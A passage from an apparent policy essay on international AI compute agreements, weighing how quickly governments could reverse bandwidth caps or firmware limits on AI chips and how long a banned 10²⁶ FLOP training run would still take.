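A bandwidth cap is easy to reverse. Technicians could flip the switches or replace the cables in a hall far faster than the Air Force could rewire its B-52Hs. Scher and Thiergart concede that a government could break the agreement very easily if its policy changed, and that a treaty meant to last for decades would need something more permanent.

They also see advantages in this, because governments may be more willing to accept a limit that they can lift if they leave the treaty or if large training runs become safe. They argue that more permanent mechanisms would eventually face the same problem, because a state with years to prepare could build its own chips without any limits.

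Limits in firmware may be even easier to reverse, because nobody has to touch the hardware. Chips of this kind normally accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so an owner can't change it alone. But if the manufacturer could release a version without the limit, its government could order it to do so. A rival might ask for a design that nobody can update, but then nobody could fix its security flaws either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* lists how to change the limits securely after manufacture as an open research question.

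The speed of reversal matters less if the violation takes a long time. A restored bomber is dangerous as soon as it has a crew and weapons, but an owner who removes a bandwidth cap still has to complete the training run. On Parshall's figures, a hall with 20,000 H100s would need about ten weeks for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. If cameras showed the change within a day, the other government would have most of that time to respond, but a hall with 100,000 H100s would finish in about two weeks.
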